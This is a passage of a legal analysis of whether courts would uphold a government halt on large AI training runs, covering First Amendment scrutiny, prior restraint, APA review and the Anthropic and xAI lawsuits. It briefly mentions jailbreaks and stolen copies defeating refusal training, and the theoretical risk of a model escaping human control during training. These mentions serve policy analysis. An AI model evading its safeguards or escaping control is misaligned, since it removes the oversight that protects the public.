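A developer would compare its own position to those facts. Training a language model requires computation as printing requires ink, and a compute threshold exempts all but a handful of large companies. Nearly all the training runs stopped by the order would probably be for general-purpose models that produce text.

The government would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore for a year under a public health law after an investigator saw prostitution there. The owners objected that the closure would stop them from selling books. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the law was aimed at prostitution, not bookselling. Almost any penalty can make it harder for someone to speak, and a bookstore has no special right to ignore the health code. The Court would have looked more closely if the punished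 conduct had been expressive, or if the law had inevitably singled out people engaged in expression.

The comparison with *Arcara* favors the government if the halt is really about danger. A threshold based on computation applies to a model that designs proteins or steers drones as well as to a chatbot. Language models also write software and operate computers, so officials can worry about what a model will do regardless of what it says. But *Arcara* isn't a perfect match, because the prostitution in that case contributed nothing to the books on sale, while training is what makes a model able to produce text.

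The *Bernstein* judges reasoned that a city can require a building permit even for a newspaper's printing plant, because the rule covers all construction and gives officials little opportunity for censorship. They distinguished an export license specifically for encryption source code, which regularly subjected scientists' work to review by a government censor. A halt on AI training defined by computation and danger resembles the building permit. If Congress instead banned only "systems that generate text and images", the law would be more like a permit required only for printing plants.

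A pending case may show how courts treat a ban on a tool for making expression. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny* calls the law badly drafted and overbroad. The law targets the pictures a tool produces, so a win for xAI would not necessarily protect training in general.

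A court would probably treat a halt defined by computation as a rule about conduct. A developer would have a better chance if the order referred to language, opinions or particular kinds of content, or if officials stopped one company after it had criticized them. In August, Anthropic won a retaliation claim based on its public statements, and a developer could bring the same kind of claim over a halt even if training is not speech. In an ordinary case, a cautious judge might leave open whether training is speech, assume that the halt burdens some speech and ask whether the government can justify it.

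## If the First Amendment applies, could a halt still be upheld?

Even if a halt on AI training burdens some speech, a court could uphold it if the government has a strong enough reason and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. How strong the reason must be depends largely on how the order defines the banned training. If the government could document the danger, a compute-based halt would have a good chance of being upheld, much better than a halt on models that can say certain things.

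### How courts choose a level of scrutiny

| Level | When courts use it | What it takes to uphold the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule doesn't restrict speech | A legitimate goal and some rational connection to it; the challenger has to disprove both |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule burdens speech, but not because of its content | An important goal, and a burden not substantially greater than the goal requires |
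| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on the topic or message of the speech | A compelling goal, and no less restrictive measure that would work as well |

The government nearly always wins under rational-basis review and rarely wins under strict scrutiny.

When a rule burdens speech, courts choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny mainly by asking whether the rule depends on the speech's content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the limits depended on a sign's message, even though the town had shown no hostility to the church. Strict scrutiny also applies to a neutrally worded rule if the government adopted it because it disliked a message.

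A threshold of 10²⁷ operations is content-neutral on its face, so a developer would need evidence that it was a pretext for something else, such as stopping chatbots from criticizing the government.

### A compute threshold under *O'Brien*

Courts usually review a content-neutral rule about conduct under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court assumed that the burning was partly expression and upheld his conviction anyway. Under its test, a rule is valid if it meets four conditions:

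1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

If Congress banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations for six months, its power over interstate commerce should satisfy the first condition. A halt ordered by the executive branch might not satisfy it, but a judge would probably have already set that order aside for lack of statutory authority.

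Preventing mass deaths is plainly important, so the dispute over the second condition would be about whether the danger is real and whether a halt would reduce it. *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, which Congress feared would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court held that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", and sent the case back for more evidence. After 18 months of factfinding, the Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997, deferring to Congress's predictions. If Congress passed a training ban in a week without hearings, the government might have to assemble its evidence while defending the ban in court.

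The third condition depends on which danger officials cite. A fear that a model will break into power grids on its own is unrelated to anyone's ideas, while a fear that it will persuade people to vote a certain way is entirely about expression. Help with weapons falls between the two, because the harm comes from an attack but a person first has to read the instructions. A general threshold would probably still count as neutral if weapons were one danger among several. *O'Brien* also discourages judges from striking down an otherwise valid law because of what some legislators said. The Court upheld the law in that case even though several members of Congress had made clear that they disliked people who burned draft cards.

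Under *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a rule meets the fourth condition if the government would achieve its goal less effectively without it and the rule doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive measure. A threshold that misses some dangerous small models could pass, since Congress may deal with part of a problem, but stopping harmless large models is harder to justify.

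The government must also seriously consider narrower alternatives to a halt. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The state had not shown that it had seriously tried narrower tools, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A developer would likewise argue that the government had not seriously tried safety tests or limits on release.

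A six-month ban supported by a good evidentiary record would more likely than not be upheld. Developers could keep running their existing models, train smaller ones and publish research, so the loss of speech would be modest. An indefinite ban would be harder to defend, especially if officials made no effort while it was in force to find out whether narrower rules would work.

### A halt on models that can explain certain things

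Suppose Congress bans the training of any model "able to explain how to make a biological weapon". To apply the ban, an official would have to judge a model by what its answers convey. A court that regarded those answers as speech would therefore probably call the ban content-based, even if the government argued that it concerns a dangerous ability and not an opinion.

The government made a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Congress had made it a crime to give foreign terrorist groups "material support", which included training and expert advice. Some Americans wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that *O'Brien* applied because the law regulated conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed, because whether these people broke the law depended on what they said to the group.

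The Court still upheld the law, 6–3, under a more demanding test. It gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive branch that even peaceful help would free up a terrorist group's resources for violence. It reasoned that predictions about national security often have to rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". But the law covered only support given in coordination with foreign terrorist groups, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organizations. An American AI lab is domestic, and usually a lawful business with no link to terrorists.

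Under ordinary strict scrutiny, stopping a biological attack is certainly a compelling interest, but proving that the model would contribute to one is harder. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California relied on psychological studies to defend its ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court found that the studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression, and held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice." The government would therefore need evidence that the model gives a would-be attacker substantially more help than a library or an older model does.

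The government would also have to explain why no narrower measure would work. The developer could remove dangerous papers from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or offer full answers only to vetted biologists. Since 1999, federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it for a violent crime. The developer would cite that law as proof that Congress can punish dangerous teaching without banning everything that might provide it. The government would answer that safeguards can fail and that prosecution after an attack comes too late for the victims.

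The weapons ban might survive if the government had very strong evidence, but the developer would be more likely to win. A ban on models "able to produce persuasive political arguments" would almost certainly fail, because the Constitution doesn't let the government protect people from being persuaded. Congress could more easily defend a ban on a dangerous ability that didn't depend on a human reader. A ban on models "able to break into computer systems without human help" describes what a machine does, so the *Corley* court's distinction between what code tells a person and what it makes a computer do would favor the government.

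### When a license to train looks like censorship

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterward. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because the public never sees what the government suppressed. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused 6–3 to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

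Requiring a license to train can look like a prior restraint. If a large training run needs an official's approval before it starts, and the resulting model is speech, the official decides in advance whether that speech will exist. The approvals in the Sanders–Casar bill would be open to this objection.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the main case on how such a system has to work. Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him although it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a theater owner could wait months for a court to overrule the censors. Under *Freedman*, a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Any restraint before the judge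 rules must be brief, and the judge has to rule promptly.

An AI agency would struggle to meet those conditions. It would have to sue within days or weeks each time it wanted to refuse a license, and prove its case about a model that didn't exist yet. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* decision, the judges faulted the export licensing of encryption code for lacking these safeguards.

The government would reply that *Freedman* applies to censors, and that an official who counts operations isn't one. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people and had turned down some rallies for legalizing marijuana. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the *Freedman* safeguards were unnecessary because the permit decisions weren't based on what people would say. The city still needed clear standards for refusing a permit, and applicants needed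 a way to challenge a refusal in court. A training license would resemble the park permit if it depended on how well a company protects its weights, but it would resemble the film board's approval if it depended on an official's opinion of the values a model will express.

The best-known prior restraint on dangerous technical information came in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act treats information on nuclear weapon design as restricted even if a private citizen works it out, and lets the government ask a court to block its disclosure.

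In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to a nuclear war, after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

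Six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had studied the bomb as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is weak precedent.

It does show that at least one judge would restrict core speech when the feared harm was catastrophic and a specific statute authorized the restraint. Upholding a training halt would be less drastic, because a halt leaves everyone free to publish what they know. A halt would also be harder to defeat with a letter to a newspaper, because a rival would still need an enormous cluster of chips to do the forbidden training. But a foreign lab could undermine the halt in a similar way by releasing the weights of an equally capable model while it was in force.

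### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent decision for the government. In 2024 Congress banned American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The app had more than 170 million users in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, then applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had defended the law on the grounds that China could use the app to collect Americans' personal data and to secretly manipulate what they saw. Only the second reason concerned content. The Court relied on the first and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A government defending a halt could make the same argument if some legislators worried about theft of model weights and others about propaganda.

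TikTok argued that China had no need to get data this way and was unlikely to try. The Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's contrary judgment and noted that lawmakers often have to act on predictions without complete evidence. It also rejected the narrower options TikTok proposed, including disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, because intermediate scrutiny gives the government some latitude in choosing a solution.

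Much of the Court's reasoning in the TikTok case carries over to a domestic developer. A court could again assume that speech is involved, look for a reason unrelated to content, and defer to a well-supported forecast. But the reason for singling out one company doesn't carry over. Courts are usually suspicious of laws that burden only a few speakers, such as the ink tax in *Minneapolis Star*. The Court accepted the special treatment of TikTok because a foreign adversary could control it, and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. A lab with American owners could argue that the only foreign threat is theft, and that the government should prevent the theft rather than halt the lab's training.

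The burdens differ too. ByteDance could keep TikTok running by selling it, but a developer can't escape a halt through a sale. On the other hand, a training halt wouldn't silence anyone who is speaking now, whereas TikTok's users were already speaking to each other every day.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. He was also glad that the Court had not relied on the classified evidence the government filed without showing it to TikTok. Some justices would likely be just as uneasy if an agency based a halt on secret test results.

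### xAI's suits against California and Colorado

xAI has brought the main speech challenges to state rules on how companies develop AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted work. xAI sued in December 2025, a few days before the law took effect. According to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

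On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Either of two tests might apply to laws that compel such speech. *Zauderer* (1985) requires only that a factual and uncontroversial disclosure be reasonably connected to the state's goal. *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires that the disclosure directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

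Judge Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He found the takings claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reported.

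*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants the more lenient test for factual disclosures. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard. At the argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over.

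xAI's suit against Colorado has produced no ruling on the Constitution. The company sued in April 2026 over a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that the complaint called developing a model an "expressive act". The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, but its announcement relied on equal protection, so it didn't need to adopt xAI's theory of training. Adopting it would have been awkward for a government that might later defend a halt.

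On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement after all sides asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado then repealed the law and passed a narrower one on May 14. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The state has agreed not to enforce the new law until the court rules on an injunction, and xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for one, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). In early October the suit was still pending and a hearing on those rules was coming up, according to Auton AI News' *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*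 (2026).

Disclosure cases can't settle whether a halt is valid, because a disclosure law makes a company say something, while a halt makes it stop a computation. Judge Bernal could treat the summaries required by AB 2013 as speech without deciding whether training is speech, so neither side in a halt case could claim that he had answered that question. He stressed that the law contained no "plan to regulate or censor models based on the datasets" behind them, but a halt on models trained on particular ideas would contain such a plan.

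The cases are more informative about the reports that a halt statute would probably require. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, find that courts have been more skeptical when the state demands judgments instead of facts. The Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require cell phone shops to warn customers about radiation guidelines, but it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation. It recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations while temporarily blocking reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A duty to publish an essay on whether a model might cause a catastrophe is therefore more open to challenge than a duty to report how many operations a training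 run will use, which looks fairly safe.

xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools might have tested how courts review a ban on an AI capability. But in September the judge denied an injunction mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The company has appealed.

### How likely is the harm, and would less do?

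Judge Learned Hand proposed that courts weigh the gravity of an evil "discounted by its improbability". By that logic, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths counts as much as the certain loss of 1,000 lives. The Supreme Court used the formula in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) to uphold the convictions of Communist leaders. Courts have since made it much harder to punish political advocacy, partly because Hand's approach can justify almost any restriction if the predicted harm is frightening enough. Judge Warren reasoned similarly to Hand in *Progressive*, and a judge facing a claim that AI could kill millions would probably be tempted to do the same.

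No judge could verify a 1-in-1,000 estimate, so the evidence behind it would matter more than the number. The government could show how a dangerous ability grew from one model to the next as developers used more computation. It could also run a trial in which untrained people plan a laboratory task, some with a model's help and others with only the internet. Results that outside testers had repeated would be more convincing than a single demonstration. The government's case would be weaker if models that anyone can already use had the same ability, just as Hansen's letter weakened its case in *Progressive*. Anthropic made that objection to the June 2026 order.

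The claim that a future model might escape human control would be harder to prove, because it relies more on theory and on behavior in artificial tests. Under *Turner*, a court might defer to Congress if Congress had heard experts on both sides and explained its conclusion. The court would defer less to an official who announced the same conclusion in a two-page letter.

The government would also need to explain why it couldn't use a narrower rule.

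| Narrower measure | What it could prevent | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Theft by criminals or foreign spies | Harm from the developer's own use of the model |
| Limits on release | Misuse by the public | Theft, or loss of control inside the company |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Most ordinary misuse | Jailbreaks, and stolen copies with the safeguards removed |
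| Tests during training, with a stop if the model fails | Dangerous abilities that tests can detect | Abilities that the tests overlook |

Much depends on when the danger begins, as it does for the right to a hearing before an order. If the danger begins only at release, limits on release would prevent most of the harm, and a training ban would look excessive even under intermediate scrutiny. The government's case is much stronger if, before release, thieves could steal the weights or the developer would use the model to run its own systems.

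The developer's best alternative to a halt is probably testing during training, which would stop only the runs found to be dangerous. In response, the government would have to show that current tests miss too much, perhaps with examples of models that passed and later proved dangerous. That evidence would support a temporary halt while researchers build better tests, but it would be a poor reason to continue the halt once they had succeeded.

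## How would courts review a halt order, and could they block it quickly?

A developer that received a halt order could ask a federal judge to suspend it within days, long before the court ruled on whether the order was lawful. If the halt lasted only six months, that early decision might be the only one that mattered. A judge would probably suspend an executive halt that relied on a strained reading of an old statute. If Congress had clearly authorized the halt and the agency had documented the danger, the developer would probably have to stop training while it sued.

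### Getting into court

A developer named in the order could easily show standing. Its suppliers now have a better chance of showing it than before. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to car makers, because rules meant to reduce gasoline use would predictably reduce the producers' sales. A chip maker could similarly argue that a halt on large training runs would predictably reduce its sales.

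The APA allows suits only over "final" agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. A letter ordering a developer to stop training meets both conditions, and the developer can sue without disobeying it first. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA ordered an Idaho couple to undo construction work on their land and said they faced fines of up to $75,000 a day. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could sue at once.

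Even a social media post can be final agency action. In February 2026 Secretary Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The government later argued that the post had no legal effect because he had no authority to issue such a ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because accepting it would put the most clearly unauthorized orders beyond review.

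A halt signed by the President is harder to challenge. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued after losing a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. It also held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final, because it had no direct effect until the President sent the results to Congress. Congress could create the same obstacle by letting the President halt training on an agency's recommendation. The recommendation would not be final, and the APA would not cover the President's decision.

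If an agency carries out the President's directive, challengers can usually sue the agency, as Anthropic did after the President told every agency to stop using its products. The California court found that eight civilian agencies and the Pentagon had violated section 558 of the APA, which bars agencies from issuing orders or sanctions not "authorized by law". Anthropic lost this claim against five other agencies, including Commerce, because it had not shown that their actions were final.

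### Public comment and the agency's evidence

An agency that halted training through a general rule without public comment would need an exception to the APA's comment requirement, such as "good cause", which applies when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted good cause for rules issued after the September 11 attacks that let officials revoke the certificates of pilots they considered security risks. Ten years later, in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC*, the court rejected the FCC's claim that a fund for telephone captioning was about to run out of money, because the agency had made no factual findings to support it.

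An AI agency would therefore need evidence that the danger could arise before a comment period ended. It might also argue that developers would rush to start large runs if they knew a halt was coming, though this argument would be weak if the halt also stopped runs already under way. Courts have accepted a similar reason for price controls, because sellers can raise prices before a freeze begins.

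The exception for military and foreign affairs is no easier to use for a domestic halt. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit required the government to show that public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". A halt timed to match a secret agreement with China might qualify, but one based on a general fear that China will steal model weights probably would not.

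Letters to individual developers are exempt from the comment requirement if they are genuine adjudications. If every developer got the same letter, with no findings about its own models, a court might treat the letters as a rule.

A developer could also argue that the halt was arbitrary. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided, and government lawyers can't offer a better explanation later. Under *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), an agency changing its policy must also consider people who relied on the old one. A developer that had bought chips for a planned training run would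 cite that case.

The California ruling on Anthropic shows in detail what an inadequate record looks like. The Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk consisted mainly of a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the company's contract.

| What a halt record should contain | What the court found in the Pentagon's record |
|---|---|
| Test results that show the danger named in the statute | A memo that linked the rising risk partly to Anthropic's statements to the press |
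| Evidence that officials gathered before deciding | An analysis dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result |
| Reasons why security rules, release limits or a shorter pause would not work | A bare assertion that nothing less intrusive was available |
| The developer's response and the agency's answer to it | No advance notice of the factual basis for the decision |
| An assessment by the official whom the regulations name | An assessment by Michael, not by the intelligence official responsible |
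| One consistent explanation | A claim that Anthropic could shut off a deployed model, which the government later dropped |

The agency should also explain in the record why it chose its threshold and what would end the halt. If it set the threshold at 10²⁷ operations, it should show why runs just above that number concern it more than runs just below.

A court can also consider officials' private messages when there are signs of bad faith. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The judge accepted the email as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext, although it wasn't part of the official record.

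### What a developer can still argue under export law

Most of these arguments are unavailable if Commerce acts under ECRA, because section 4821 of title 50 exempts actions under that statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. A developer could not argue under the APA that Commerce skipped public comment or had too little evidence, and it could not rely on section 558.

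A developer halted under ECRA could still bring constitutional claims, such as that Commerce had retaliated against its speech or denied it a fair procedure. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had fired an employee after he told it he was gay. The statute left firings to the director's judgment, but the Supreme Court let his constitutional claims proceed because Congress had not clearly barred them.

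A developer can also claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this is much harder to prove than an ordinary misreading of the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that Commerce had imposed over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had to show a clear violation of a mandatory limit, and refused to suspend the restrictions. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, comparing them to a "Hail Mary pass" in football.

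This standard would have made the June 2026 order to Anthropic difficult to defeat. A judge might think that letting someone query a model is not a "release" of its technology, yet conclude that Commerce's error was not obvious enough to meet the standard. A ban on domestic training would be easier to attack because it involves no export. The developer could also argue that ECRA's exemption from APA review covers only actions taken "under" ECRA, and so does not cover a ban unrelated to exports. Commerce would reply that a challenger could describe any misreading of ECRA as an action outside it, which would leave the exemption with little effect.

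The other statutes give the government less protection. The DPA has its own procedure for regulations, which normally includes a 30-day comment period, but the APA's judicial review provisions still apply. Courts also regularly review whether sanctions decisions under IEEPA are arbitrary.

### Legion's suit over Fable 5

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June order in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, filed in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex reported its claim that the order exceeded the authority granted by both ECRA and IEEPA. The complaint also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials, which IEEPA protects, as Harvard Law Review notes. That argument would help only if the government relied on IEEPA, but Commerce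 had relied on export law.

Legion's claim of urgent harm had a weakness, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). The government could have asked why a company that had worked without the model until June could not return to an older one. Legion would also have had to deal with ECRA's exemption from APA review, because vacating an order is an APA remedy.

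Commerce lifted the last controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on Legion's claims is publicly known. Once Legion could use the model again, a court had nothing to suspend. The government would normally ask a judge to dismiss such a case as moot. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government took a man off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court let his suit continue because that promise did not rule out relisting him for the same kind of conduct. Similarly, Commerce's decision to lift the controls on Fable 5 did not rule out another order. A developer could face the same mootness problem if officials imposed a short halt on training and withdrew it just before a hearing.

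### Suspending the order while the case continues

A developer can first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and which usually lasts up to 14 days. It can then seek a preliminary injunction for the rest of the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show four things:

- It is likely to win.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.
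- The balance of harms favors it.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

The last two factors largely merge when the government is the defendant. Section 705 of the APA also lets a court postpone an agency's action "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", and judges apply essentially the same four factors.

*Winter* concerned a security claim. Lower courts had ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar during training off California whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction, relying on senior officers' statements that the restriction would make the training less realistic. The Court held that possible harm to the animals did not outweigh the Navy's need to prepare for enemy submarines.

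Anthropic's suits over the supply chain designations show how much the early ruling can matter. The Pentagon had used two statutes with different routes to court, so the company filed two cases on the same day.

| Step in 2026 | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sues | March 9 | March 9 |
| Interim relief | Granted March 26 | Denied April 8 |
| Ruling on the merits | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the government |
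| Time from filing to merits ruling | 171 days | 200 days |

A six-month halt that began on March 9 would have ended on September 9, so one of these merits rulings would have come less than two weeks before the end and the other after it.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) denied interim relief without deciding who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because the company could not recover lost revenue from the government. But it considered that harm limited, mostly financial, and confined to one company. The judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict, and they gave that concern more weight.

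A developer's losses from a training halt would be irreparable for the same reason, and they could be larger, since rivals abroad might catch up while its chips sat idle. The government would answer that a mistaken injunction could do more harm than a mistaken halt. If the developer finished training and thieves copied the weights, no later ruling could retrieve them, while the losses from a mistaken halt would mostly be money and time. A judge who found the danger credible would probably accept this argument.

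The government would still need a legal basis for the halt. In the 2021 eviction case, it argued that the moratorium was saving lives as the Delta variant of COVID-19 spread, but the Supreme Court ended the moratorium because the CDC almost certainly lacked the power to impose it. An executive halt with an equally weak statutory basis could fail just as quickly, unless the judge had evidence of an imminent disaster.

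A judge could also look for a middle course, such as letting the developer finish the run if it kept the weights in a secure facility, gave government testers access and released nothing until the court ruled. That would protect the developer's investment and deal with any danger that arises only at release. It wouldn't work if officials had good evidence that the model might escape control during training.

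The losing side would appeal immediately. In 2025, after lower courts blocked Trump administration policies, the Supreme Court often let the administration enforce them while appeals continued. A developer that won an injunction might therefore be able to train for only days before a higher court put the halt back into effect.

### Whom would an injunction protect?

An injunction won by one developer would probably not protect its competitors. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the President's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges likely lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

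This limit matters less for AI training than for citizenship, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and they could all sue, separately or together. An injunction covering only one developer might give it a head start, which would push the others to file quickly and might make the judge more hesitant to grant the injunction.

The Court did not decide whether *CASA* limits relief under the APA. If an agency halted training through a general rule, a judge might still postpone the whole rule under section 705 or vacate it at the end of the case. The government has argued that this relief should also cover only the plaintiffs. The APA would not apply to a halt imposed by statute, so developers would have to seek injunctions, which *CASA* limits directly.

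Even a final victory might not end a halt. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. A developer that won only on procedure could get the same result, especially if the government argued that lifting the halt would let a dangerous run resume. The California court, however, vacated the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic because it found that the statute did not support the designation and saw no evidence that lifting the designation would cause harm.

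### Two rulings on Anthropic as a supply chain risk

The dispute began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening to designate it a supply chain risk or use the DPA to force it to provide its services. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, and the President and Hegseth announced their measures the next day.

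The Pentagon then designated the company under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary trial court. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Its definition covers "any person", and only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under it.

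In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first designation and the related directives were retaliation for protected speech. A plaintiff making this claim must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

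Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon's memo cited its behavior in the press. The Pentagon had accepted limits on how it used Claude for two years and had granted the company a top secret facility clearance, and nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

The government argued that it would have distrusted Anthropic even if the company had refused the contract terms in private. Judge Lin was not convinced, partly because Hegseth had just proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. She acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on security, but found no evidence that warranted deference in this case.

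Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Judge Lin's ruling allowed, but it doesn't explain why contractors had to stop all dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to military work.

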